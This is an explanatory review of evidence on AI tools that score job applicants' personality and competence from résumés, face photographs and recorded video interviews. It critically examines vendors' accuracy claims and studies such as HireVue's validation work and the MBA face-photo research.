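Newer language models have not clearly solved the problem with résumés. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, collected résumés and Big Five questionnaires from 72 students and asked three general language models to infer the traits. The models had low accuracy for every trait and agreed with one another less than would be expected by chance.

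### What "80% accurate" meant

At the time of the audit, Crystal advertised 80% accuracy for its predictions and Humantic AI advertised "between 80–100%". Even a good questionnaire isn't 100% accurate. The companies' more recent figures are more precise but not much clearer. Crystal's *Personality API methodology* gives an accuracy of about 85% for predictions and about 95% for people who have taken its test. Humantic AI's *People Research Agent*, a page addressed to sales teams, claims "87%+ accurate on personality", compared with 65 to 70% for a general language model. The page also compares Humantic AI with its competitors and lists it as the only one with "Validated accuracy (87%+)".

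Crystal once said that its 80% figure came from comparing predictions with "verified" profiles, which come from its own questionnaire, and adding users' ratings and endorsements. Users could rate how accurate their own profile, or that of someone they knew, seemed. Comparing predictions with a questionnaire is a legitimate test, but adding users' approval makes the result impossible to interpret, because people also approve of descriptions that contain no information about them.

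In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave a personality test to 39 students in an introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received a typed sketch headed with their own name, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. They described the reader as someone who needs to be liked, tends to be self-critical, and is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Asked to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, 34 of the 39 students answered 4 or 5. The average was 4.3. One student accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test itself a 4.

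Psychologists call this readiness to accept vague, often flattering descriptions the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. The statements can be true, but readers don't realize that they would fit almost anyone else equally well. Forer's students gave the sketch 85% of the maximum rating. Crystal now advertises 85% accuracy, and although the match is a coincidence, a vendor could get that level of approval by sending everyone the same description.

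People also accept such descriptions from a computer. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants answered dummy personality questions and received a report from a fictitious algorithm. Everyone got the same report, and on average they rated its accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. Trying a tool out doesn't necessarily show people that it doesn't work. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote text while a meter supposedly registered their emotions. The readings were random and many of the writers tested the meter as they wrote, but their median rating was still "slightly accurate".

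People can rate two personality profiles as about equally accurate even when the profiles disagree. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a language model and then fill in a standard questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58, which is respectable for this field but leaves plenty of disagreement. Participants rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. A vendor that wants to use customers' opinions as evidence could show people their own profile next to a stranger's, with the names removed, and compare how often they recognise their own with the 50% expected from guessing.

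Humantic AI has also cited a better kind of evidence. It says the psychologist Tom Janz compared predicted with observed behaviour for 120 people and found an average correlation of 0.71 across 16 factors. The company converts this to "85%+ accuracy" and says it matches or beats the best psychometric tests. A correlation of 0.71 would be outstanding, but it corresponds to a hit rate of 75%. The company may have reached the 85% figure by adding half the correlation to 50%, the same shortcut that inflated the percentages for narcissism on LinkedIn.

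The 0.71 is also hard to reconcile with the audit. If scores from résumés and scores from LinkedIn both correlated with a trait at 0.71, they would correlate with each other at about 0.50 (0.71²) or more. The audit found correlations below 0.25 for six of Humantic AI's nine traits. The narrow group of students and the months between the two runs could each explain part of the difference. Janz may also have tested a different version of the software.

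In *Pasting your DISC scores into ChatGPT?* (2026), Crystal warns customers that a competing chatbot's account of someone's test results "will sound right" even where the chatbot is guessing. Crystal gave the questionnaire results of 100 people to its own system and to four general models, and a judge graded the written profiles without knowing which system had produced them. When two personality types were nearly tied, Crystal's system wrote "leaning" instead of "you are" 93% of the time, and none of the others did so in more than 5% of cases. That wording is more honest, but Crystal devised the checks, and only its own system had access to its rules. Every profile also began with a completed questionnaire, so the benchmark did not test the profiles that Crystal creates from LinkedIn alone.

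### Identical CVs, different scores

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International ran a simpler repeat test on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The scores it tested rate how well an applicant matches a job description, not the applicant's personality. This should be easier to rate, since most of the relevant facts are written down.

Two Privacy International staff members wrote plain CVs, one for a legal officer post and one for a technologist post. The group created ten identical listings for each post and sent the same CV to all ten (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that Talenteria scored the legal CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 and the technologist's CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, and eight of the ten technologist applications received the same 28%. In Talenteria's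 AI-run video interviews, one applicant's scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0 on different occasions.

Differences of that size can determine whether an application is rejected. The group set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, a limit that fell inside the range of scores for the legal CV. The filter also applied this limit inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

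Privacy International also had ChatGPT write CVs from the staff members' real job histories and the full text of the listing. These scored higher than the human-written CVs on both platforms, even though they contained unfilled placeholders where a degree or university should have been. Manatal gave one of them both 55% and 78% in identical applications. The group calls the pattern "AI favouritism" but suspects keyword matching, and Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV tailored to a listing contains more matching terms. The test can't show whether the platforms favoured AI writing or matching keywords, because the human CVs were bare lists of education and work, while ChatGPT had the listing to copy from. A person who borrowed the same phrases might have gained as much. Koizumi and colleagues similarly found that ratings usually rose when they used a language model to tailor real résumés to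 a job.

Talenteria also said that it has since replaced models of the GPT-4 generation with newer ones and now lets recruiters override a score. It added that qualified people may weigh the same CV differently, which is true, and Privacy International did not measure how much human recruiters vary. The test used only one CV for each post, so it also can't show how large the noise is compared with the differences between real applicants. If their scores run from 2 to 9, a spread of 1.73 will rarely put the worst above the best, but it will often change who passes a cutoff. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so an employer with a vacancy open for six weeks may be comparing applicants scored by different software. Manatal did not reply to Privacy International.

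### What a passed test would leave unproved

A vendor can pass the simplest repeat test, scoring the same file twice, without improving its predictions. Software that saves its first score for a file and returns it every time will achieve a correlation of 1.00. Crystal had a perfect result on identical files, but its scores from a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile still differed.

A product that passed every test in the audit might still be measuring something other than character. It might consistently score people by their sex, age, native language or profession and label the result "Steadiness". Only a comparison with something outside the tool can rule this out, because a score with a reliability of 0.95 could have a correlation with the true trait of anywhere from zero to 0.97.

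## Personality inferred from a photograph of the face

A face changes slowly, so software that scores faces can give a person similar scores on repeat tests just by responding to appearance. Two studies provide most of the evidence that such scores reflect more than appearance. In the first, researchers trained a neural network to predict questionnaire answers from photographs. In the second, researchers used a later version to predict the careers of business graduates.

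### Training a network on selfies and questionnaires

Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, recruited Russian-speaking adults through advertisements on social networks. In return for a free personality report, volunteers answered 75 questions and uploaded photographs of themselves, ideally with a neutral expression, good light and no make-up. Of the 25,202 people who took part, 12,447 remained after the team had removed careless answers, fake pictures and strong expressions. Their photographs became trait scores in four steps:

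1. Software turned each photograph grey, cropped it to the face and moved the pupils to a standard position.
2. A first network, trained on about two million faces from the web, reduced the picture to 128 numbers. Its purpose was to capture what stays the same across different photographs of one person.
3. A second network learned to predict the five questionnaire scores from those numbers. The team trained one version for men and another for women, so neither could score well just by recognising a person's sex.
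4. The team tested both versions on people left out of the training, 505 men and 740 women, and averaged the scores from each person's photographs.

The table gives the correlations with the questionnaire and, in brackets, the hit rates from the formula given earlier.

| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 (62%) | 0.34 (61%) |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 (57%) | 0.28 (59%) |
| Extraversion | 0.19 (56%) | 0.27 (59%) |
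| Agreeableness | 0.21 (57%) | 0.24 (58%) |
| Openness | 0.19 (56%) | 0.14 (54%) |

The average correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a hit rate of 58%. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that a face "can hardly replace traditional personality measures", but say strangers do no better. In the research they cite, strangers' ratings correlate with self-reports at -0.01 to 0.29, while ratings by relatives and colleagues correlate at 0.30 to 0.49.

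Some of the 0.24 correlation probably has little to do with the shape of the face. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, and conscientiousness, the best-predicted trait, tends to rise with age. The analysis separates volunteers by sex but not by age, so a network could predict conscientiousness partly by recognising age. The volunteers also chose which photographs to send. Kachur and colleagues call such a photograph a "behavioural act" and say that they cannot separate the effects of make-up, camera angle and slight expressions from those of facial features.

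Their review of earlier work suggests that these choices matter. When another team applied machine learning to three-dimensional face scans taken under controlled conditions, the correlations were 0.11 to 0.21 for men and -0.06 to 0.11 for women. That study had only about 400 people of each sex, so its weaker results may partly reflect a lack of training data. In a study with human judges, the correlation for openness was 0.17 when the people being judged held a standard pose and 0.35 when they posed as they liked.

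### The photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used a version of the network that Kachur's team had retrained on a larger sample of 128,453 people. They applied it to the LinkedIn photographs of 70,593 men and 26,316 women who had graduated from leading American MBA programmes since 2000. They looked for relationships between the resulting "Photo Big 5" and each graduate's school rank, first job, pay and later moves.

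For pay, they ran a regression to find the combination of the five scores that best predicted it. They ranked everyone by that combination and compared the predicted pay of the top and bottom fifths. The "desirable" personality is therefore whichever mixture of scores goes with higher pay in this sample, and it differs between men and women. The gap shrank as the researchers added controls:

| Controls, added one after another | Pay gap, men | Pay gap, women |
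|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Attractiveness and properties of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The properties of the photograph include blur, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and signs of editing. Adding these and a computer's rating of attractiveness removed more than half of the gap among men.

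Guenzel and colleagues compare the 4.3% pay gap for men with the 3.5% gap between Black and White men in the same regression. This makes the photographs seem more predictive than they are, because the 4.3% is the gap between the top and bottom fifths of a ranking, while the 3.5% is the gap between the averages of two whole groups. Pay varies so widely among these graduates that the 4.3% gap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03. An employer who used the scores to guess which men would earn above the median would be right about 51% of the time. The five scores alone also explain little of the variation in school rank, 0.1% among men and 1.2% among women.

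The method would find a gap even if the scores were random, because it uses the weights that fit best. Judging by the published standard errors, five random scores would typically produce gaps of 1% to 2% in starting pay. The main result is larger than that, so it is not due to chance. The result for pay growth over five years could easily be due to chance, since the reported gaps are 2.2% for men and 2.4% for women, and random scores would give about 2% and nearly 3%.

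The same problem affects the study's check on academic ability. In a smaller sample from top schools, the gap hardly changed when the researchers controlled for grades and admission test scores. The gap was about 22% among 883 men and 16% among 217 women, but in samples that small, random scores would produce gaps of roughly 14% for men and 15% for women.

The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, models pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, without seeing anyone's actual salary. Two colleagues who match on all five factors get the same figure even if one earns twice as much. The study can therefore show that certain faces are more common in jobs that tend to pay well, but not that high scorers earn more than colleagues in the same position or do the job better.

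A revised version, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), again describes the scores' predictive power as comparable to that of race, attractiveness and education. It adds that graduates tend to enter occupations that value their traits and earn more when they do. The 2026 abstract omits the 2025 abstract's claim that the method is "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes" and mentions industry screening only as an ethical concern.

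### Does a score that predicts pay measure personality?

None of the 96,000 graduates took a personality test for the study. The claim that the scores measure their personality rests on the earlier validation with Russian volunteers, most of whom were not business graduates posing for employers. There is a way to check whether the scores still behave like personality scores in the new sample. Traits go together in known patterns, so photo scores that measure them should show roughly the same patterns. Among men, they don't:

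| Pair of traits, men | Questionnaires, Russian volunteers | Photo scores, Russian volunteers | Photo scores, MBA graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | -0.30 |
| Agreeableness and openness | 0.20 | -0.32 | -0.51 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | -0.12 | -0.40 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | -0.09 | 0.74 |

Among men, agreeableness and conscientiousness are positively correlated in the questionnaires but negatively correlated in the scores from the MBA photographs. The retrained network's scores for men seem to partly measure something other than these traits. Business schools' selection of students can also change how traits are related, but this explanation seems less likely because selection would have to be very strong to reverse correlations of this size. Conscientiousness, extraversion and openness are also so closely correlated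 in the photo scores that the regression can barely separate their associations with pay.

Some evidence supports Guenzel and colleagues. In their results, conscientiousness was associated with attending a better school and extraversion with higher pay, as questionnaire research would predict. For 273 people, scores from LinkedIn photographs also broadly agreed with scores from student directory photographs taken eight years earlier on average. These scores were more consistent than those from the résumé tools. But an attractive or privileged-looking student will often still look that way eight years later, so the agreement doesn't show which quality the network detects.

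One rival explanation is that employers reward certain faces regardless of the person's character. *When Does Beauty Pay*, another study of MBA graduates, found that attractive graduates earned 2.4% more over 15 years, and the most attractive 10% earned over 11% more. Guenzel and colleagues control for attractiveness, but they use a single computer-generated rating, and a face can look competent, trustworthy or upper-class without being attractive. A study of financial analysts described by the University of Cambridge avoids this ambiguity by treating what software extracts from LinkedIn photographs as first impressions, which can affect a career even if they are wrong.

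Photographs also reflect money and effort. A graduate who pays for a good haircut, dental work and a professional portrait may come from a richer family or put more effort into job applications. Controlling for blur and glasses removes little of this influence, and the study has no measure of family background. The control for race is also approximate, since the software's classifications correlated with students' own descriptions at 0.51 to 0.77. An imprecise control removes only part of a variable's influence, and the rest can appear in the regression as an effect of personality.

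Another difficulty is that many of the pictures must have been taken after the first job began, so a well-paid job may have affected the picture. Men in the sample were 30 on average when they graduated, but software estimated their average age in the photographs at 34.

A fairly simple study could settle much of this. Researchers would give a few thousand graduates a good personality questionnaire and score photographs of them taken before business school. If the photo scores predict careers because they measure personality, most of their predictive power should disappear once the analysis controls for the questionnaire results and corrects for their measurement error. If it remains, the network is detecting something else in the face.

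### Why a face might reveal character

Both teams give reasons to expect some relationship between face and personality. Genes influence facial structure, and they account for perhaps 30% to 60% of the differences between people in the Big Five traits. Hormones such as testosterone may affect both the growing skull and behaviour. Other people's reactions to a face can also shape character. For example, people expect someone with a babyish face to be warm and submissive, and that person may come to behave that way. Kachur and colleagues add that habitual expressions can leave wrinkles.

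These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Eye colour is also strongly heritable, but it would reveal personality only if some of the same genes, or genes inherited together, affected both. The hormonal argument relies partly on the ratio of a face's width to its height, which researchers have linked to aggression, dominance and deceit. If testosterone raised this ratio, men should have higher ratios than women. *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a new evaluation that found no difference between the sexes. Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook Likes studies, reported in 2017 that the ratio did not predict how people described their own behaviour.

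The social mechanism doesn't require a biological link between face and personality, but it is a poor reason for employers to use the scores. If people become less confident because others have always treated their faces as unimpressive, a tool that gives them lower scores repeats the treatment that caused the difference.

Guenzel and colleagues say that their research should not be read as advocacy for screening applicants by face. They argue that even software adjusted to give equal results for men and women or for different races would reject some people within each group because of features they can hardly change. They add that someone who has worked hard to become more reliable may look the same as before. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that this growth could be "overlooked — and ultimately disincentivized".

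### Sexual orientation, politics and the camera

The best-known dispute over what such networks detect concerns sexual orientation. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used pictures from an American dating website. Shown one gay and one straight man, their classifier picked the gay man 81% of the time, and it was right 71% of the time for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski thought the result fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation.

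Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied with *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses and beards. Using only seven yes-or-no questions about things like eyeshadow, hair length and outdoor work, they could tell lesbian from straight women 70% of the time, close to the network's 71%. They also argued that straight men more often photograph themselves from below, which makes the jaw look larger.

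Wang and Kosinski had listed grooming among the cues from the start and reported that the outline of the face alone was informative. This fairly answers the point about eyeshadow, but camera angle also changes the outline. John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) tested several of these explanations on 20,910 new dating photographs. The network again did better than chance, at 68% for men and 77% for women, and Leuner found no relationship between head angle and orientation, which weakens part of the critics' case. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% and 72%. Blurring hides most of a face's structure and leaves brightness and colour, so much of the accuracy probably came from the picture or its styling.

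Research on political views has done more to separate the effect of the face itself from that of pose, lighting and grooming. In 2021, Kosinski reported that a neural network using profile pictures of more than a million people could tell which person was liberal and which was conservative in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when both people were of the same age, sex and ethnicity. In 2024, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and controlled pose, lighting and grooming. After controlling for age, sex and ethnicity, they found that the algorithm's predictions correlated with political views at 0.22 and human raters' predictions at 0.21.

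The laboratory result is the strongest evidence in this field that a face itself carries some information about the mind, because it is hard to explain by selfie angles. But a correlation of 0.22 would distinguish a liberal from a conservative in only about 60% of pairs, which is roughly half the network's earlier advantage over chance. The much smaller sample may explain some of the drop. No comparable laboratory study supports the correlation of 0.36 for conscientiousness, and a vendor who scores LinkedIn pictures has none of the laboratory's controls.

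### Physiognomy, old and new

Physiognomy is the practice of reading character from the face. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable in the 1770s, and a century later the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by their jaws and foreheads. Critics say the new tools revive this tradition. Gizmodo filed the MBA study under "phrenology", which strictly means reading character from the skull.

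Defenders can fairly say that a correlation isn't false just because physiognomists made similar claims. A stronger criticism accepts the correlations but disputes the explanation. People treat each other differently based on their faces, and they dress, pose and groom themselves according to the groups they belong to. A network trained on the resulting photographs will find patterns. Calling those patterns "conscientiousness" or "criminality" mistakes the effects of treatment and custom for facts about a person's nature, and the label is then used to justify more of the same treatment. Lombroso's prisoners differed from free men partly because poverty and the courts affected who went to prison. A larger sample would have made his measurements more precise without correcting for that selection effect.

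This objection applies strongly to tools that claim to find an inner nature, and to any use of them to refuse someone a job. It applies less to a researcher who says only that photographs contain clues and measures how many. The laboratory study of politics also shows that pose and grooming cannot explain everything, but not whether the rest comes from biology or from a lifetime of being treated in a certain way.

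According to a 2016 article in *The Washington Post*, the Israeli start-up Faception offered 15 classifiers that sorted faces into types such as terrorist, paedophile, white-collar offender, professional poker player and person with a high IQ. The company claimed 80% accuracy for some of them and said that it had a contract with a homeland security agency. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, promised not to make the classifiers for negative traits available to the general public.

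Faception offered two demonstrations as evidence. It said that its software had classified nine of the eleven attackers in the 2015 Paris massacre as terrorists. That figure means little without the number of innocent people who would get the same label, since software that called every young man a terrorist would have identified all eleven. At a poker tournament, the company picked four of 50 amateurs as likely to do best, and two of them were among the three finalists. Random picks would do that well only about 1.4% of the time, but this was one tournament, reported by the company selling the software, and a company that tries enough demonstrations will eventually get a good result by chance. Even an established link between faces and poker skill would not be evidence that software can identify terrorists from their faces.

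Scoring faces no longer requires a specialised company. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which popular chatbots relied on arbitrary facial features to judge whether people were trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. Kachur's team trained its network on thousands of questionnaires and published the error, but an employer who uploads an applicant's photograph to a chatbot gets a judgement with no such training or published error behind it.

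## Personality and competence scored from recorded video interviews

A recorded interview gives software far more data than a photograph does. The applicant talks for several minutes, usually about work, so the recording captures their words, voice and facial movements. Vendors have sold scores based on all three.

Hickman and colleagues built a system of this kind and published how it works. They collected 1,073 mock interviews from three groups: 324 online workers, who spoke for about three minutes each, and 432 and 317 students, who spoke for about seven. Each group answered different questions. The interviews became trait scores in four steps:

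1. Speech recognition turned each interview into text. Software then counted words, two-word phrases and the share of words in categories such as anxiety.
2. A second program measured the voice, including its pitch, loudness, speed and hoarseness.
3. A third program measured the position of the head and 19 small facial movements, such as the pull at the corner of the mouth in a smile.
4. An elastic net, the form of regression Härtel's team used on LinkedIn profiles, found the weights that best reproduced known Big Five scores.

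The known scores came from personality questionnaires, which most participants filled in, and from trained raters, at least three of whom watched each recording and judged the speaker's traits. The team trained a separate model for each combination of score source, trait and group, 30 in all.

### Words, voice and face

The models trained on ratings relied mainly on words for every trait except extraversion. Words received more than 80% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. For conscientiousness they received 54%, and the face only 9%. For extraversion, the voice received 38%, words 34% and the face 28%. People who talked a lot, loudly and fast, and who smiled intermittently, scored as more extraverted. Using long words raised the conscientiousness score, and saying "help" and "love" raised the agreeableness score. These cues make sense, but an applicant who knew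 about them could easily produce them.

A channel can have a large weight without making the score more accurate. The benchmark in *AVI-Personality* tests accuracy more directly by comparing models that received different parts of the same recordings, which show 646 Americans applying for a fictitious management traineeship. The table gives the best result in each category as the average squared difference from trained observers' ratings on a five-point scale, so lower is better.

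| What the model received | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
| Words, voice and face together | 0.123 |
| Words only | 0.125 |
| Face and movement only | 0.161 |
| Voice only | 0.190 |

Adding voice and face data to the words reduced the error by less than 2%, which could be due to chance in a test on 130 people. Two unrelated vision models had exactly the same error on all four traits, probably because neither had learned anything useful and both gave every applicant nearly the same score. If so, a vendor could get an error of about 0.21 by giving everyone the average score, and the best voice model barely improved on that.

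### Training on ratings or on self-reports

The choice of ground truth affected accuracy more than the channel did. When Hickman and colleagues tested their models on new people from the same group, models trained on raters' judgments correlated with such judgments at 0.40 on average, while models trained on self-reports correlated with self-reports at only 0.12. When the models were applied to a different group with different questions, the correlations were 0.37 for those trained on raters' judgments and about 0.07 (a hit rate of 52%) for those trained on self-reports.

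To test reliability, the team recorded another 99 students answering the same questions twice, about two weeks apart. The next table covers only the models trained on ratings. Its last column compares one model's score for the first interview with a different model's score for the second, much as if two vendors had each interviewed the same applicant.

| Trait | Agreement with raters | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
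|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Extraversion is easy to see and hear, and the software scored it about as well as a single human rater would. Emotional stability is mostly hidden, and two models' scores for it were almost unrelated. All of these reliabilities are well below 0.90, the textbook minimum for decisions about individuals.

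The models trained on self-reports also produced scores that were fairly consistent but wrong. Their emotional stability scores correlated at 0.76 between the two interviews, higher than anything in the table, but in new groups these scores correlated with people's own answers at only about 0.10. The software was responding to something stable in how people speak or look that had little to do with how emotionally stable they said they were.

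A model trained on ratings can support a vendor's claim that an applicant comes across as conscientious to trained strangers who watch a few minutes of video, but not the claim that the applicant is conscientious. In this study, raters' judgments of conscientiousness were almost unrelated to self-reports, with an average correlation of 0.09. Self-reports have their own faults, so the raters may have been right more often than that figure suggests, but a vendor would have to show it. There is even less evidence for claims that such a model reveals how applicants see themselves or what they are like in private.

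The interview questions may explain part of the gap. Observers in *AVI-Personality* agreed with self-reported conscientiousness at 0.41, after applicants had said whether a disorganised workspace was typical of them. That is close to answering a questionnaire item aloud. It gives raters better information, but it also lets applicants present themselves as tidy. Vendors say video interviews avoid this weakness of questionnaires.

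Hickman and colleagues found that scores from the rating-trained models correlated with high school grades at up to 0.22, but none correlated significantly with college grades. They did not measure job performance. They recommend that vendors disclose their ground truth and training questions, and revalidate a model whenever they adapt it for a client.

### How HireVue dropped the face

HireVue once promoted its facial analysis. The privacy group EPIC (2021), which had filed a complaint about the product, quotes the company's claim to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, HireVue also claimed to collect "tens of thousands" of biometric data points from interviews, including intonation and emotions. In 2019 its chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, told *The Washington Post* that facial movements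 could make up 29% of a person's score.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had removed its facial analysis feature. Maurer (2021) reports in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had stopped using the feature in March 2020, after internal research showed that better language processing had made the analysis of words more predictive. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports the company's figures that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that given public concern about bias, "it wasn't worth the incremental value".

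The 29% and the 0.25% are compatible because they measure different things, and they may come from different models. Facial movements can account for a large part of a score yet add almost nothing to its accuracy if their useful information is already in the applicant's words and the rest is noise. Some applicants presumably still fell below a cutoff because of facial movements that gave the employer almost no useful information.

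HireVue was still analysing applicants' intonation when it stopped analysing their faces, according to WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). The company now bases its interview scores only on the transcript.

### Do HireVue's scores predict job performance?

In 2021 the psychologist Landers audited HireVue's video and game assessments against best practice in industrial psychology. Following best practice makes a valid test more likely, but an employer also needs to know whether people with high scores do better work. The strongest evidence on that is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Applied Psychology* in January 2024. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University.

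The study covers 15 competencies, such as adaptability and composure. Unlike most research in this field, it used recordings of real applicants, whose answers lasted about a minute and 45 seconds. The models' scores correlated with trained raters' scores at 0.66 on average, from 0.55 for team orientation to 0.74 for compassion. HireVue quotes this range in its marketing and correctly describes it as agreement with raters. For applicants interviewed twice, about six weeks apart on average, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.72, well above the 0.50 in Hickman's study but below 0.90.

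The researchers then compared scores with the later or current performance of 1,124 employees at five organisations:

| Employees | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | 0.27 |
| Insurance customer service | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
| Sporting goods call centre | Quality assurance score | 165 | 0.23 |
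| Insurance customer service | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |
| Factory maintenance | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |

The average correlation is 0.24, a hit rate of 58%. This is evidence of criterion validity, and few companies in this trade have published anything comparable. The results are similar across five employers, and three of the performance measures do not rely only on a supervisor's opinion. The true correlation may be higher. If an employer rejects low scorers, their performance never enters the data and the remaining employees differ less from one another, which usually lowers the correlation. The researchers did not correct for this.

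The results don't cover every use of the product. Four of the five groups worked in call centres, where speaking well is much of the job, so a score based on speech should work better there than for, say, accountants. The five comparisons left out six of the 15 competencies, including negotiation and willingness to learn. The team did not register its analysis plan in advance, and the interview questions and recordings remain proprietary. The company has many clients, and no one can rule out that it published its better results until an independent team repeats the work with other employers.

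The software's scores for different competencies also overlap, with an average correlation of 0.58. The communication score agreed more closely with the software's other scores (0.74) than with human ratings of communication (0.66). High marks for composure, dependability and problem solving may therefore reflect a single general judgment that the applicant gives good answers.

The study offers some reassurance about fairness. Average scores for groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity differed by at most 0.14 standard deviations in the training data and 0.20 in the samples of applicants and employees. But the researchers had to infer demographics in the training data from video thumbnails, and wrong guesses tend to make group differences look smaller. The comparisons did not include disability or accent.

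### Language models as raters

A general language model can also score an interview transcript. In 2024 Tianyi Zhang, Antonis Koutsoumpis and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, using simulated interviews with 685 people. With no training on the task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted personality traits at least as well as a purpose-built model. But their accuracy was uneven across traits, their scores varied too much when the researchers repeated the test, and they showed some biases between groups.

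Several of the same researchers got a much worse result for GPT-4 in *AVI-Personality*. Its average squared error was 0.638, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.769. If that estimate of 0.21 is right, both errors were about three times what giving everyone the average score would have produced. The best language model trained on the task had an error of 0.125. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because squared error can be large even when scores are in the right order, if they are all too high or too low. An employer who only ranks applicants might not notice this, but one who rejects everybody below 3 out of 5 would. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are old by now, and newer models may be better calibrated.

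Giving a model scored examples reduces its error. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three language models scored each applicant after reading descriptions of people from a different set of interviews, along with the scores human raters had given them. The system picked people whose behaviour resembled the applicant's but whose personality profiles contrasted, and averaged the three models' scores. Compared with the best method without examples, this cut the error by 44%, or by 17% when the two sets of interviews were swapped. A 44% cut would bring GPT-4's error in the earlier benchmark down to 0.36, still worse than giving everyone the same score.

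A better model can't make up for poor human ratings. The professional recruiters in *AVI-Personality* rated applicants' overall interview performance with a reliability of only 0.38, or 0.58 after adjusting for differences in how strict the recruiters were. Their ratings of integrity, collegiality, social versatility and eagerness to develop all reflected a single underlying impression. Ratings also varied with applicants' gender, education and ethnicity. Gender accounted for about 2% of the variation in applicants' ratings of their own openness to experience, but nearly 6% of the variation in observers' ratings of it based on answers to general questions. Education accounted for about 4% of the variation in recruiters' overall ratings, which may be partly justified, and ethnicity accounted for less than 1%.

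### Emotion and facial movement

Hiring services continued to offer emotional readings after HireVue's withdrawal. Two years later, Roemmich and colleagues published a review of 229 of them. Many such products are based on the assumption that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, reviewed more than 1,000 studies to examine the idea that facial expressions reveal emotions. It found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face. On average, adults scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also make the same face in other states, so a scowl may mean that someone is concentrating or has heard a bad joke. These patterns vary between cultures and situations. The paper does not deny that faces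 carry information, but it concludes that software that detects a scowl has not necessarily detected anger.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others replied that Barrett's team had tested too simple a theory, in which there are six emotions and each has one facial expression. They argued that people express many more emotions, often in blends, and use the voice and body as well as the face. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and researchers at Google analyzed six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression occurred in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports events. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the software had learned its categories from labels given by English-speaking raters in India, and the study linked expressions to situations without measuring what the people in the videos felt.

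Even if Cowen and Keltner are right, their findings give little support to hiring tools. A pattern that holds across millions of videos can be wrong about an individual applicant, especially in an interview, where people try to look calm. And an accurate reading of nervousness would show only that the applicant was nervous, not how well they would do the job. Hickman and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their models raw facial movements without emotion labels. A smile can then help predict raters' judgments of extraversion, whatever the person felt. A vendor that does this avoids Barrett's criticism but still has to show that its scores are valid.

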